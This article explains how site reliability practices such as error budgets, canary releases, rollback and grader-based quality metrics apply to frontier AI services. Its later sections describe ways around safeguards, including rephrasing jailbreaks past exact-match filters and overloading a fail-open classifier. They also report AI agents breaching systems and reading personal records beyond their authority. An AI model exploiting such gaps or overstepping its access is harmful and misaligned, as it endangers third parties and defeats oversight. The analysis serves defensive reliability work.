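# Site reliability engineering practices in frontier AI model deployment

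## Site reliability engineering and the parts of an AI service that change

Site reliability engineering (SRE) applies engineering methods to running large software services. SRE teams set measurable targets for how well a service must work, release changes gradually and keep a fast way to undo them. The discipline began at Google in 2003. Google introduced it to the public in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, and it has since spread to many other companies. Google has now completely rewritten the book, partly to account for AI.

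The companies that make frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) run large services too. Machines in data centers answer requests that people send over the internet, and engineers change the product while people are using it. Some site reliability engineers have moved into frontier AI. Todd Underwood founded Google's SRE group for machine learning, worked briefly at OpenAI, and was leading reliability at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by 2025, when he was the guest on the Google podcast episode *The One with AI and Todd Underwood*.

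### A quarrel over releases

Ben Treynor Sloss, a vice president of engineering at Google, coined the term "site reliability engineering", according to Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps*. He wanted to replace the usual arrangement, in which developers wrote the software and a separate "operations" team of system administrators installed it, monitored it and fixed it when it broke. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book, he objects that manual work grows with traffic, so the operations team has to grow too. His second objection, the more expensive problem, is that the two teams have conflicting goals. Developers want people to use their new features, while operators want nothing to break, and most outages follow a change.

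The result was a long conflict over releases. Operators added requirements, such as a launch review that checked for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers avoided them by calling more of their changes "flag flips" or "incremental updates" instead of "launches", though the effect on users was much the same.

When Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 and took over a production team of seven, he staffed it with people who could write software. Over time, he capped their manual work at half their hours so that the other half went into automating the job. To settle disputes over releases, he had developers and reliability engineers agree beforehand on an error budget, the amount of failure the service is allowed. Developers can make risky launches as long as they stay within that budget.

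Google's SREs attribute roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. In Google's 2026 podcast interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the company's head of SRE said that AI agents are dramatically speeding up both the writing of code and the changing of production systems.

### Five practices on one small service

A simple web service described in Google's *Canarying Releases* can illustrate the standard practices. The service returns information such as the price of a product. A shopper's browser sends a request, and the server replies with the price and a numeric status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. The version in use is the live version, and the newly built one is the release candidate. Suppose a defect makes the candidate fail 20% of requests. If the team installs it everywhere at once, one shopper in five gets an error.

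In a staged rollout, the team releases the new version to growing groups of users, with a check before each step. The price service might go onto a few machines in one data center, then all the machines there, then machines worldwide, with the team watching it for a set time at each stage. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports that almost all updates to the company's services normally proceed this way. App makers do the same when they offer an update to a rising percentage of phones, as do companies that let people join a new service only by invitation.

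A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one. If 5% of shoppers reach the faulty price service, which has a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is only 1%. Far fewer shoppers are affected, but the fault hardly shows on a chart of total errors, so the team has to chart each version's errors separately to see it clearly. Software can then halt the release and withdraw the new version if its error rate strays too far from the old version's.

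A feature flag is a setting that turns a behavior on or off without releasing new code. For example, developers who have written a new discount calculation can ship it switched off, turn it on for a few percent of shoppers, and raise the share if the discounts are correct. If the discounts are wrong, the developers can turn off that one flag and leave the rest of the new version running. Google expects its flag systems to handle many such changes in parallel and to let an engineer reverse each one separately.

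Rollback means returning a service to its previous version. It lets the team behind the broken price service restore the old version first and look for the defect afterward, instead of having to find the defect, write a patch and release it while shoppers are still getting errors. Rollback depends on some preparation. Google recommends small releases, because a release with few changes is easier to roll back, and reproducible builds, so that the same source code yields the same program whenever it is built.

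A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow. For the price service, it would give the time of the release, the number of shoppers who saw errors, the defect, why testing missed it, and a list of repairs. Google wants a postmortem after every significant incident and especially values those for incidents that set off no alarm, since they point to gaps in the monitoring. Its postmortems assign no blame because they aim to expose and repair faults, which engineers who fear punishment have reason to hide.

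### The layers of an AI service

Google defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and at times it has had up to 70 launches in a week. Many changes to an AI product would fall outside that definition because they are edits to model weights or a prompt rather than to code.

When a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a bug, the harness, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and context, collects the request, the earlier conversation and the relevant files. It places the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, before them. A safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers, may block the request if it flags it as dangerous. The inference stack, the hardware and software that run a trained model, then computes an answer from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training.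 Most of that training consists of predicting text. Post-training later adjusts the same numbers to shape the model's behavior and tone. Default settings determine whatever the programmer has not chosen, such as how long the model reasons before it replies. A classifier may also check the answer. If the answer calls for running a program, the harness runs it and the cycle starts again.

Developers can change each of these parts while leaving the others alone. Who does so varies from company to company, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

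| Layer | A typical edit | Who usually makes it | What users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A newly trained model replaces the old one | Research and training teams | A new model name and an announcement |
| Post-training | More training on examples of the wanted behavior | Post-training and safety researchers | A new version number, or only a shift in tone or refusals |
| Inference stack | New chips, new server code, a cheaper way of computing answers | Infrastructure and reliability engineers | Rarely anything except a change in speed |
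| System prompt | A few sentences added or reworded | Product teams, with safety staff | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the prompt |
| Safety classifiers | A new rule or a stricter threshold | Safety teams | Blocked answers where there were none before |
| Harness | New code for memory, tools or caching | Product engineers | An app version number, or nothing |
| Default settings | A different preset for reasoning effort | Product teams | A changed menu entry, if there is a menu |

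In another podcast episode, Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, two members of the safety team for Google's Gemini models said that several people contribute parts of the system instructions, so the model can receive two opposite orders that nobody meant to combine. Barnes wanted reliability engineers to be able to read everything that reaches the model, because that text is its only information about its situation. Outside companies that build on a model also add their own instructions and filters to the developer's. A hospital, for example, will want the model to discuss medical procedures that a children's game should avoid.

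Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, show how hard the layers are to tell apart from outside. Over about two months in the spring of 2026 many users reported that it had become worse, and the natural suspicion was that Anthropic had altered the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarizing the company's postmortem, noted that the models were not to blame. Anthropic had made three edits around them:

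- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium", because some users were waiting very long for answers.
- On March 26 it changed the harness so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop the model's older reasoning. A bug made this happen again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to make answers shorter, and the quality of the code suffered.

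Anthropic explained that each edit affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It undid the last of them on April 20. According to Anthropic's account in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, programmers who called the same models directly through the company's API, without the Claude Code harness, noticed no such decline.

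Underwood has a rule of thumb for finding the fault when a model gives bad answers. If the model is brand new, the fault probably lies with the people who trained it. If it has worked for weeks without being changed and goes bad on the same day as five others, he would look for a systems problem, since five models are unlikely to go bad at once.

### Three differences from ordinary software

The price service returns the same price every time until somebody changes the price. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The inference stack usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, with

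$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Since each token affects all the later ones, one different draw near the start can lead to a different answer. This weakens any single test. A model that gets a given question wrong 5% of the time passes one trial 95% of the time, and it has about a 36% chance of passing twenty trials in a row.

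In practice, the same input seldom recurs. Tiengo Ferreira, who spent years on search ranking before joining the Gemini team, remembers that work as "somewhat deterministic", with a well-defined exchange between user and machine. Conversations with a model have no such bounds. Barnes added that they can be very long and carry context between sessions, so an engineer who reads the log of a single exchange may still not know what produced the answer.

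A wrong answer also raises no error code. In its worked example, Google's *Implementing SLOs* counts responses with a code in the 500s as failures and all others as successes, so a fluent but false paragraph would count as a success. Underwood gives the example of a payment fraud detection system whose model labels every transaction as fraud. The servers are up and respond promptly, but the shop can't take any payments, and he agreed with his host that the system "might as well be down".

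Ordinary services also fail silently. The price service, for example, could return the wrong price with a success code. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens its chapter on outages in which no single component fails by describing a day in 2019 when people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly found none. But the owner of a price service can look up the right price, and Google suggests checking a service in this way, by feeding it records whose correct results are known and counting the matches. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such list of right answers.

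This gap predates chatbots. In *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020), Arnold, Boston and colleagues at IBM observed that canary releases and automatic rollback need a meaningful signal of quality, which model deployments often lack. They proposed using a second model to estimate accuracy on unlabeled live requests, together with business measures such as click rates. The Gemini team has thumbs-down buttons, written comments and social media posts, which Barnes called a very partial glimpse of what users experience.

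The remaining difference is that a change to a model or its system prompt normally affects much more of the service than a change to ordinary code. Engineers try to keep code changes small and self-contained, so that a mistake in the discount code affects little besides discounts. They do not always succeed, since a shared library or configuration file can bring down a whole site. A model uses the same weights to answer questions about chemistry, poetry and tax, with no separate section for each subject, so changing them can affect every kind of answer. The system prompt is likewise included with every request.

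On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final response. InfoQ (2026) reported that weeks of internal testing before the release had found no regressions. Broader tests during the later investigation found a 3% drop in quality on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Tiengo Ferreira described the same pattern in repairs, where his team fixes a fault and the fix causes something else to happen. He also doubts that anyone can sort these side effects neatly by department, and asked whether a model flattering its users is a safety problem or a quality problem.

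Changes to some layers affect more users than changes to others. The narrowest edit that Google's two guests discussed is a filter that matches the exact wording of one known jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules. The filter affects only people who use that wording, and anyone who rephrases the prompt gets past it. A classifier for a whole subject, such as weapons, affects more people. Underwood, at Anthropic, worried about the extreme case, in which the live check itself goes wrong and shuts down every session.

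## Setting reliability targets and error budgets for a model service

The error budget that Treynor Sloss used to settle disputes over releases depends on two other numbers. Google's engineers first choose a service level indicator (SLI), a measure of how well the service is working, and then set a service level objective (SLO), the value the indicator should reach over a stated period. The budget is the amount of failure the objective allows. The team tracks how fast it uses up the budget, and everyone involved agrees beforehand on what happens when it runs out.

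### The arithmetic of a budget

Google recommends making the indicator a fraction, the number of good events divided by the number of all events. For the price service, that is the share of requests that the server answers without an error. An objective of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. Over 30 days, that allows

$$(1 - 0.999) \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

of complete outage. The same budget works for counts of requests. If a service receives 3 million requests in four weeks, it may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half the budget. Google usually counts requests because its services run all over the world and some part of them is nearly always up.

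Google's *Embracing Risk* gives several reasons not to aim for 100% reliability. People using a phone that works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. Each step also costs more, sometimes 100 times as much as the step before. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% recovers 0.09% of requests, which is worth about $900. And since most outages follow a change, a team that was allowed no failures could never update anything. Google tries to beat its targets only slightly, because a large surplus means the team could have released more.

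Burn rate measures how fast a service is spending its budget, compared with the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the period:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{observed failure rate}}{1 - \text{objective}}$$

With an objective of 99.9% over 30 days, a steady failure rate of 0.1% gives a burn rate of 1, and the error budget lasts the full 30 days. At a 1% failure rate, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

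Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer, at any hour, when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. These correspond to burn rates of 14.4 and 6. Using 10% in three days only opens a ticket for working hours. Google also checks a shorter window, five minutes for the one-hour rule, so that the alarm stops soon after the errors do.

The method works less well when traffic is very low or the objective is very high. Under a 99.9% objective, a service with only ten requests an hour can have seven failed requests in 30 days, and each one uses 13.9% of its budget. Under a 99.999% objective, a total outage exhausts the month's budget in 26 seconds, before a warning could reach anyone. Google's remedy is to release a change to 1% of users first, so that a change that fails completely for those users would take 43 minutes to exhaust the budget.

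An error budget constrains a team only if there is an agreement about what happens when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample agreement for a fictional mobile game. If the game exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team halts every release except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its objective. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, and the chief technology officer settles disputes over the calculation.

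GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, uses a milder version. Its *Engineering Error Budgets* gives each product group an error budget of about 20 minutes per 28 days, and a group that exceeds it has to put reliability ahead of new features. Temporary exceptions need approval from a product director and a senior infrastructure manager. GitLab let one group run at 99.79% while it worked on long-term scaling, with a review date in April 2026.

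### Uptime and speed

Uptime targets transfer directly to an AI service because a model server returns status codes like any other server. Google Cloud suggests that customers building AI systems aim for a 99.9% success rate on calls. Speed targets need a small adjustment because a model sends its answer token by token, so a limit on total time would mostly measure answer length. Google Cloud's example target is instead a wait of under 500 milliseconds for the first token on 99% of requests. OpenAI sells reserved capacity with a contractual 99.9% uptime and, for its GPT-5.5 model, a speed above 50 tokens per second 99% of the time.

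Measured uptime has been well below 99.9% for at least one large developer. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the availability of Anthropic's API at around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. On its public status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the 90 days to June 10 and 99.46% for the 90 days to August 26. A 99.9% objective allows about 2.2 hours of disruption in 90 days, so the API would have used more than nine times its error budget in the first period and more than five times in the last.

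In August 2025 Anthropic aimed for 99.9% uptime on Priority Tier, its plan for customers who reserved capacity. It later lowered the target to 99.5% and stopped selling the plan. The lower target is worse for customers, but it fits Google's condition that the people running a service must agree they can meet the objective in normal circumstances. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that used five times its error budget every quarter would almost never release anything.

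Complaints have risen across the industry too. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites figures from Ookla, which counted the days when user reports about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four major apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may come from user growth, since an app with more users gets more complaints per fault.

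A published uptime figure is also only a rough measure of what any one customer experienced. OpenAI's *System status* combines all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and OpenAI warns that individual results vary. The length of an outage also doesn't determine how much of the error budget it used. Anthropic listed an incident on November 16, 2026 that affected its apps and API for 73 minutes. At a 99.9% target, that incident used 1.7 times the 30-day budget if every request failed, but only about 17% of it if one request in ten failed. Anthropic gave the start and end times but not the share of requests that failed, which is needed to calculate how much of the budget was used.

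### Answer quality and the grader

Status codes don't show whether an answer is right, so a quality indicator needs a grader to judge a sample of answers. People can grade some of them, but for large samples developers often use another model that follows written criteria. The indicator is the share of sampled answers that the grader passes, which can differ considerably from the share that are good.

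Two numbers describe a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true rate of bad answers is $p$, the grader will flag a share

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 98%. If 0.5% of answers are bad, the grader flags 2.44% of answers, and most of those are false alarms. If a release then doubles the true rate of bad answers to 1%, the flagged share rises only to 2.88%, an increase of less than a fifth.

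A larger sample can still reveal the change. With a perfect grader, a team that compares the weeks before and after a release needs about 4,700 graded answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, under the usual 5% limit on false positives. With the imperfect grader, it needs about 21,000 from each. A popular chatbot can easily supply that many, but a specialist product, or a single subject such as tax law, may not.

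Since the formula is known, a team can also solve it for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is only as accurate as the team's estimates of its grader's error rates. If the specificity slips from 98% to 97.5% while the product stays the same, the corrected rate of bad answers rises from 0.5% to about 1.07%, which looks just like the doubling. An update to the grading model could cause such a slip, as could users who start asking about a subject it judges badly. Checking for a slip requires many answers that people have confirmed as good. A test on 1,000 of them measures the specificity only to within about 0.9 percentage points, and getting within 0.1 points takes about 75,000.

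Reviewers can save work by rechecking only the answers the grader flags. Out of 100,000 answers with 500 bad ones, the grader flags 450 of the bad answers and 1,990 good ones. Reviewers read those 2,440 answers and, if they judge correctly, count 450 bad. If the number of bad answers doubles to 1,000 and the grader still flags 90% of them, the count also doubles, to 900. Reviewers never see the bad answers that the grader passes. If the grader makes the same factual error as the model, the count stays low no matter how often the model repeats that error.

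### Separate budgets for different failures

With a single quality score, a clumsy sentence counts the same as a dangerous instruction. *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, proposes a separate error budget for each type of failure: 10% for irrelevant answers, 5% for factual errors, 1% for output in the wrong format and 0.1% for safety violations. Google Cloud also suggests keeping harmful output below 0.1%. Neither source gives data to support its numbers.

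The general idea of separating kinds of failure has better support. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault promptly while the app keeps running, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the app shows one user's private contacts to another. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, also distinguishes an agent's success at its task from catastrophic outcomes and broken constraints when it discusses measures for release decisions.

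Pooling can also hide failures that affect a small group of users. GitLab tells its teams to fix whatever produces the most failures. In one of its examples, a busy endpoint where about 9% of requests are slow takes priority over a quiet one where half are. This is sensible for slow pages, but if 1% of a chatbot's traffic concerns drug doses and the model gets half of those answers wrong, the overall score falls by only half a percentage point.

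However, Google's alerting rules give strange results when budgets are separate. The table below applies the one-hour paging rule, a burn rate of 14.4, to the four proposed budgets. The last column shows the burn rate that a grader with 98% specificity would produce if the model made no mistakes.

| Type of failure | Budget proposed by tianpan.co | Failure rate that pages an engineer | Apparent burn rate of a flawless model |
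|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violation | 0.1% | 1.44% | 20 |
| Wrong format | 1% | 14.4% | 0, since a program can check the format exactly |
| Factual error | 5% | 72% | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant answer | 10% | Over 100%, so never | 0.2 |

For safety violations, the grader's false alarms would be enough to page the on-call engineer around the clock. Keeping them within a tenth of the error budget would require a specificity of 99.99%, so in practice a budget this small depends on people reviewing the flagged answers.

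Factual errors have the opposite problem, because a model would have to get 72% of its answers wrong before the one-hour rule paged anyone. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, about the drop that Anthropic measured after its April system prompt edit. The burn rate is then 1.6, and the budget runs out in 19 days without a page. Only the three-day rule would catch the drop, by opening a ticket. tianpan.co recommends comparing the current score with a rolling average of the past week or month and raising an alarm when it moves by more than two standard deviations. That should catch a sudden fall, but during a slow decline the average falls too, so the alarm may never sound and the team still needs the fixed objective.

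The accuracy objective depends partly on the service's current performance. According to tianpan.co, a 95% target is not useful for a system that answers 82% of questions correctly. In one Google example, a service that succeeded on 97.123% of requests starts with an objective of 97%. Google treats this as a first draft to revise as the team learns what users need, since current performance may be better or worse than users need.

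A small percentage can also mean a large number of people. A service that gives a million answers a day and stays just within a 0.1% budget for harmful output produces nearly 1,000 harmful answers daily. A company might accept that many rude or tasteless answers, but it is much harder to say whether any budget makes sense for catastrophic harm.

### Targets for the safeguards

Like any service, safety classifiers can be slow, overloaded or down, so a developer can set an objective for their coverage, meaning the share of traffic they check. Google already uses coverage indicators for batch processing systems, measuring the share of records processed successfully.

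Google also notes that this measure may miss records that never reached the system because of a misconfiguration. A classifier could have the same problem. If engineers launch a new app that sends requests straight to the model, those requests bypass the classifier, but its log still shows that it checked everything it received. The team therefore has to take the total from the inference stack, which handles every answer, and match each answer to a classifier's verdict.

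The share of dangerous requests a classifier stops depends on its accuracy as well as its coverage. A classifier that checks 99.9% of traffic and recognizes 90% of dangerous requests stops about 89.9% of them. Raising coverage to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point, while raising the recognition rate to 91% adds about one point. This assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly across checked and unchecked traffic. If people who want dangerous answers find the gap, a few unchecked minutes matter far more than their share of traffic would suggest.

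When a classifier is down, the service can either block the requests that the classifier should have checked (failing closed) or let them through (failing open). Suppose the model and the classifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the service fails closed, users get answers only when both are working, about 99.8% of the time, so the outage allowance has to rise from 43.2 minutes a month to about 86. Adding an equally reliable classifier to check the answers raises it to about 130. If the service fails open, uptime stays at 99.9%, but with one classifier, traffic goes unchecked for about 43 minutes a month. At 10 million requests a day, about 300,000 requests a month would go unchecked.

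Failing open avoids interrupting people's work for little gain, since nearly all of those requests are harmless. It also avoids the situation Underwood worried about, in which a faulty check shuts down every session. Failing closed protects against the few people looking for ways around the classifier. Someone who discovers that heavy traffic disables it could cause the overload deliberately and then ask for what it would have blocked. Failing closed also makes the fault obvious, because users complain within minutes and the outage counts against the uptime budget. When a service fails open, hardly anyone outside has a reason to complain, so the service needs a separate alarm for requests that go unchecked. A slow classifier forces the same decision, because a first-token target of 500 milliseconds has to cover both the request check and the model's work.

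When the classifier fails, a team that wants to block requests on dangerous subjects and let the rest through has to sort them by some other means, such as a simple keyword filter, a backup classifier or the type of customer account. Google Cloud recommends falling back to a simpler model when a component fails. For an AI developer, that could mean sending traffic to an older model that is not capable enough to need the same checks. Users would still get answers, though worse ones. Google measures the share of responses that a service gives in its normal, undegraded state, and the team can use this indicator to count the classifier's outage against a quality budget.

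## Whether catastrophic harms can have an error budget

Error budgets suit services whose failures are frequent but minor. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), co-written by one of the people behind error budgets, states that the method worked well for simple web services. It adds that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data, and that these need "error budgets of zero".

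An error budget of zero doesn't work. The burn rate is undefined when the allowed failure rate is zero, and a rule that halts releases when the budget runs out would either forbid every release or take effect only after the harm has occurred. Google similarly argues that any 100% target leaves a team able only to react to failures. A budget above zero avoids these problems but requires someone to accept some rate of catastrophe.

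### Five assumptions about failure

Error budgets are hard to apply to some catastrophic harms. Someone could use a model's help to make a weapon that kills many people. Hackers could use a model to shut down hospitals or a power grid. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, could break into a system without authorization. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his coauthors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from certain frontier AI laws.

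An error budget assumes that each failure is small. A failed request to the price service delays a shopper by a few seconds, so the share of failed requests is a fair measure of the damage. In an attack on computer systems, even a tiny share of failures can cause enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of Windows machines but disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals worldwide, according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*. That was an accident, and an attacker could do more damage by choosing which machines to hit.

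An error budget also requires failures frequent enough to count. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends resetting the budget every quarter instead of every month for mature services with targets above 99.99%, because they are allowed so little downtime. A budget for a harm tolerated once in a thousand years would have to run for centuries, far longer than any model stays in use. No big AI-enabled tragedy had yet happened when the Harvard Gazette interviewed Casper in October 2026.

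Agents exceeding their authority are more common. The same article reported that they breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026, but the count is unreliable. India's computer emergency agency described cases in which agents read business records containing personal information without the organizations noticing. Business Standard reported that the organizations found out because the AI providers disclosed it. Google relies on its monitoring system as a neutral party between developers and reliability engineers, whereas here the count came from the companies whose agents had done the damage.

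Using an error budget also assumes that the service can recover. Restoring the old version of the price service ends the errors, and shoppers can reload the page. Withdrawing a model does not retrieve information it has already given out, such as instructions for a weapon. Similarly, a thief who copied medical records still has them after the hospital's computers are running again.

Counting failures also treats them all as equally serious. Google admits that this is an approximation, since a failed sign-up matters more than a failed background check for new email, but over millions of requests it usually works. Dangerous answers vary far more in severity, since an answer that is useless to a curious student could help a trained chemist with a laboratory. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, so that developers know which to fix first. Anthropic's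 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily other people could find it.

Finally, the company has to be entitled to accept the failures. Google matches each service's risk to what the business is willing to bear, and product managers set the reliability target. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen its target to get a larger budget. This is reasonable when the losses fall on the company and on customers who can leave. But the victims of an attack may never have used the model, and they had no say in the target. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) makes this objection to risk thresholds in general. A 1% chance of catastrophe may sound tiny to someone with billions invested in continuing, but other people have to bear the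 risk. Freese considers the choice of threshold political, whatever numbers go into it.

Minor overreach by agents comes closest to meeting all five assumptions. If an agent in a test environment edits a file outside its assigned folder, the developer can log the event, restore the file and count it against an objective. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that recent incidents with rogue agents came mostly from oversight and engineering flaws, which known security practices can reduce. If so, counting the small cases would help engineers find those flaws. It would not limit how bad the worst case could be, because a flaw that exposes a harmless file can also expose a hospital's network.

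### What a million clean tests show

A developer might hope to prove that the failure rate is low enough by testing before release. Suppose it runs $n$ tests of a model's safeguards and none fails. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

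$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

A failure here is an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. A million tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 failures per million requests, which would be 36,000 a week on a service that handles 12 billion requests a week. The true number may be much lower, or zero. Most failures would harm nobody, because causing harm also takes intent, skill and often materials.

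The upper bound on the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests. To show that failures happen less than once in a given period, a service must run for about three such periods without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one failure a week takes 36 billion requests without a failure, or three weeks of traffic. Ruling out a rate above one failure in ten years takes thirty years without a failure.

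Testing only on dangerous prompts gives a much tighter bound. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, 120,000 dangerous requests arrive each week. A failure rate of 3 per million among them allows 0.36 failures a week, or about one every three weeks. But the bound holds only if the test prompts are like a random sample of what attackers will send.

Test prompts are not a representative sample of real use, because developers and the testers they hire write them before release, from attacks they know or can imagine. Tiengo Ferreira of Google's Gemini team said that his team cannot predict every failure mode in advance. To find the worst problems before launch, the team uses automated red teaming, in which software tries many hostile and ordinary inputs on the model. This can show that a fault exists, but not how often users will run into it. Some situations also get less testing than others.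 Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 announcement, acknowledges that the company's automated behavior audit has less visibility into very long tasks and settings with several agents.

Tests are also seldom independent. A thousand rewordings of one prompt may provide little more evidence than a single test, so the effective $n$ can be much smaller than the number of prompts.

Attackers, meanwhile, can keep trying. If a safeguard lets through one attempt in a thousand, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

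$$1 - 0.999^k$$

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Software can make that many attempts cheaply. According to Anthropic, people who illicitly copy the abilities of advanced models already do so through thousands of fake accounts. Developers can cut the sequence short by banning accounts that repeatedly trigger a classifier. Real attempts aren't independent, which sometimes helps the defender, because a good safeguard may block every variant of an approach. It also helps the attacker, who can reuse a wording that works and pass it on to others.

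### Industries that do set a rate

None of this rules out an acceptable rate of catastrophe in principle, and other industries set one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a 1988 standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred such conditions could meet the standard and still suffer one of these failures every 10 million flight hours.

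British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dam engineers in the United States and Australia use comparable figures.

These limits differ from error budgets, which let a software team use any leftover budget for riskier releases. A nuclear operator in the middle band must keep making the plant safer even though it already meets the upper limit.

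Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A company that releases a model with dangerous abilities therefore accepts some chance of misuse, whether or not it names a rate.

Supporters of "red lines" for AI want some risks ruled out altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A company can keep an absolute rule about its own conduct, such as never releasing a model with a certain ability. But it can't guarantee an outcome that depends on what millions of people do with a model it has released, so releasing a model means accepting some rate of harm, whether or not the company states that rate.

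### Measuring the rate and choosing it

Aviation engineers can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing alone either. That would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Instead, they calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, which come from long records of use. If a part and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA did not extend this method to software because, according to its 1988 guidance, nobody can estimate how many errors remain after development and testing.

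An AI developer can multiply the failure rates of its safeguards to get a combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and the classifier misses one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in 100,000. But wording that makes a dangerous request look harmless may cause both the model and the classifier to fail. If the classifier misses half of the requests that the model wrongly answers, the actual rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher.

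AI companies have mostly avoided stating an acceptable rate of catastrophic harm. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or pause deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk and don't specify the likelihood or severity of harm. Many developers also judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines.

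*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how well companies define the risk they will tolerate. The evaluators wanted a maximum risk for each kind of harm, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. OpenAI's framework got 16%, with partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

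Laws and bills so far have mostly set how severe an event must be to count as critical, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but not how often society would tolerate one. A draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress uses similar numbers to limit when the government can intervene. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reported that the US government could block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or at least $1 billion of property was at risk. This limit on intervention doesn't amount to permission to cause smaller harms.

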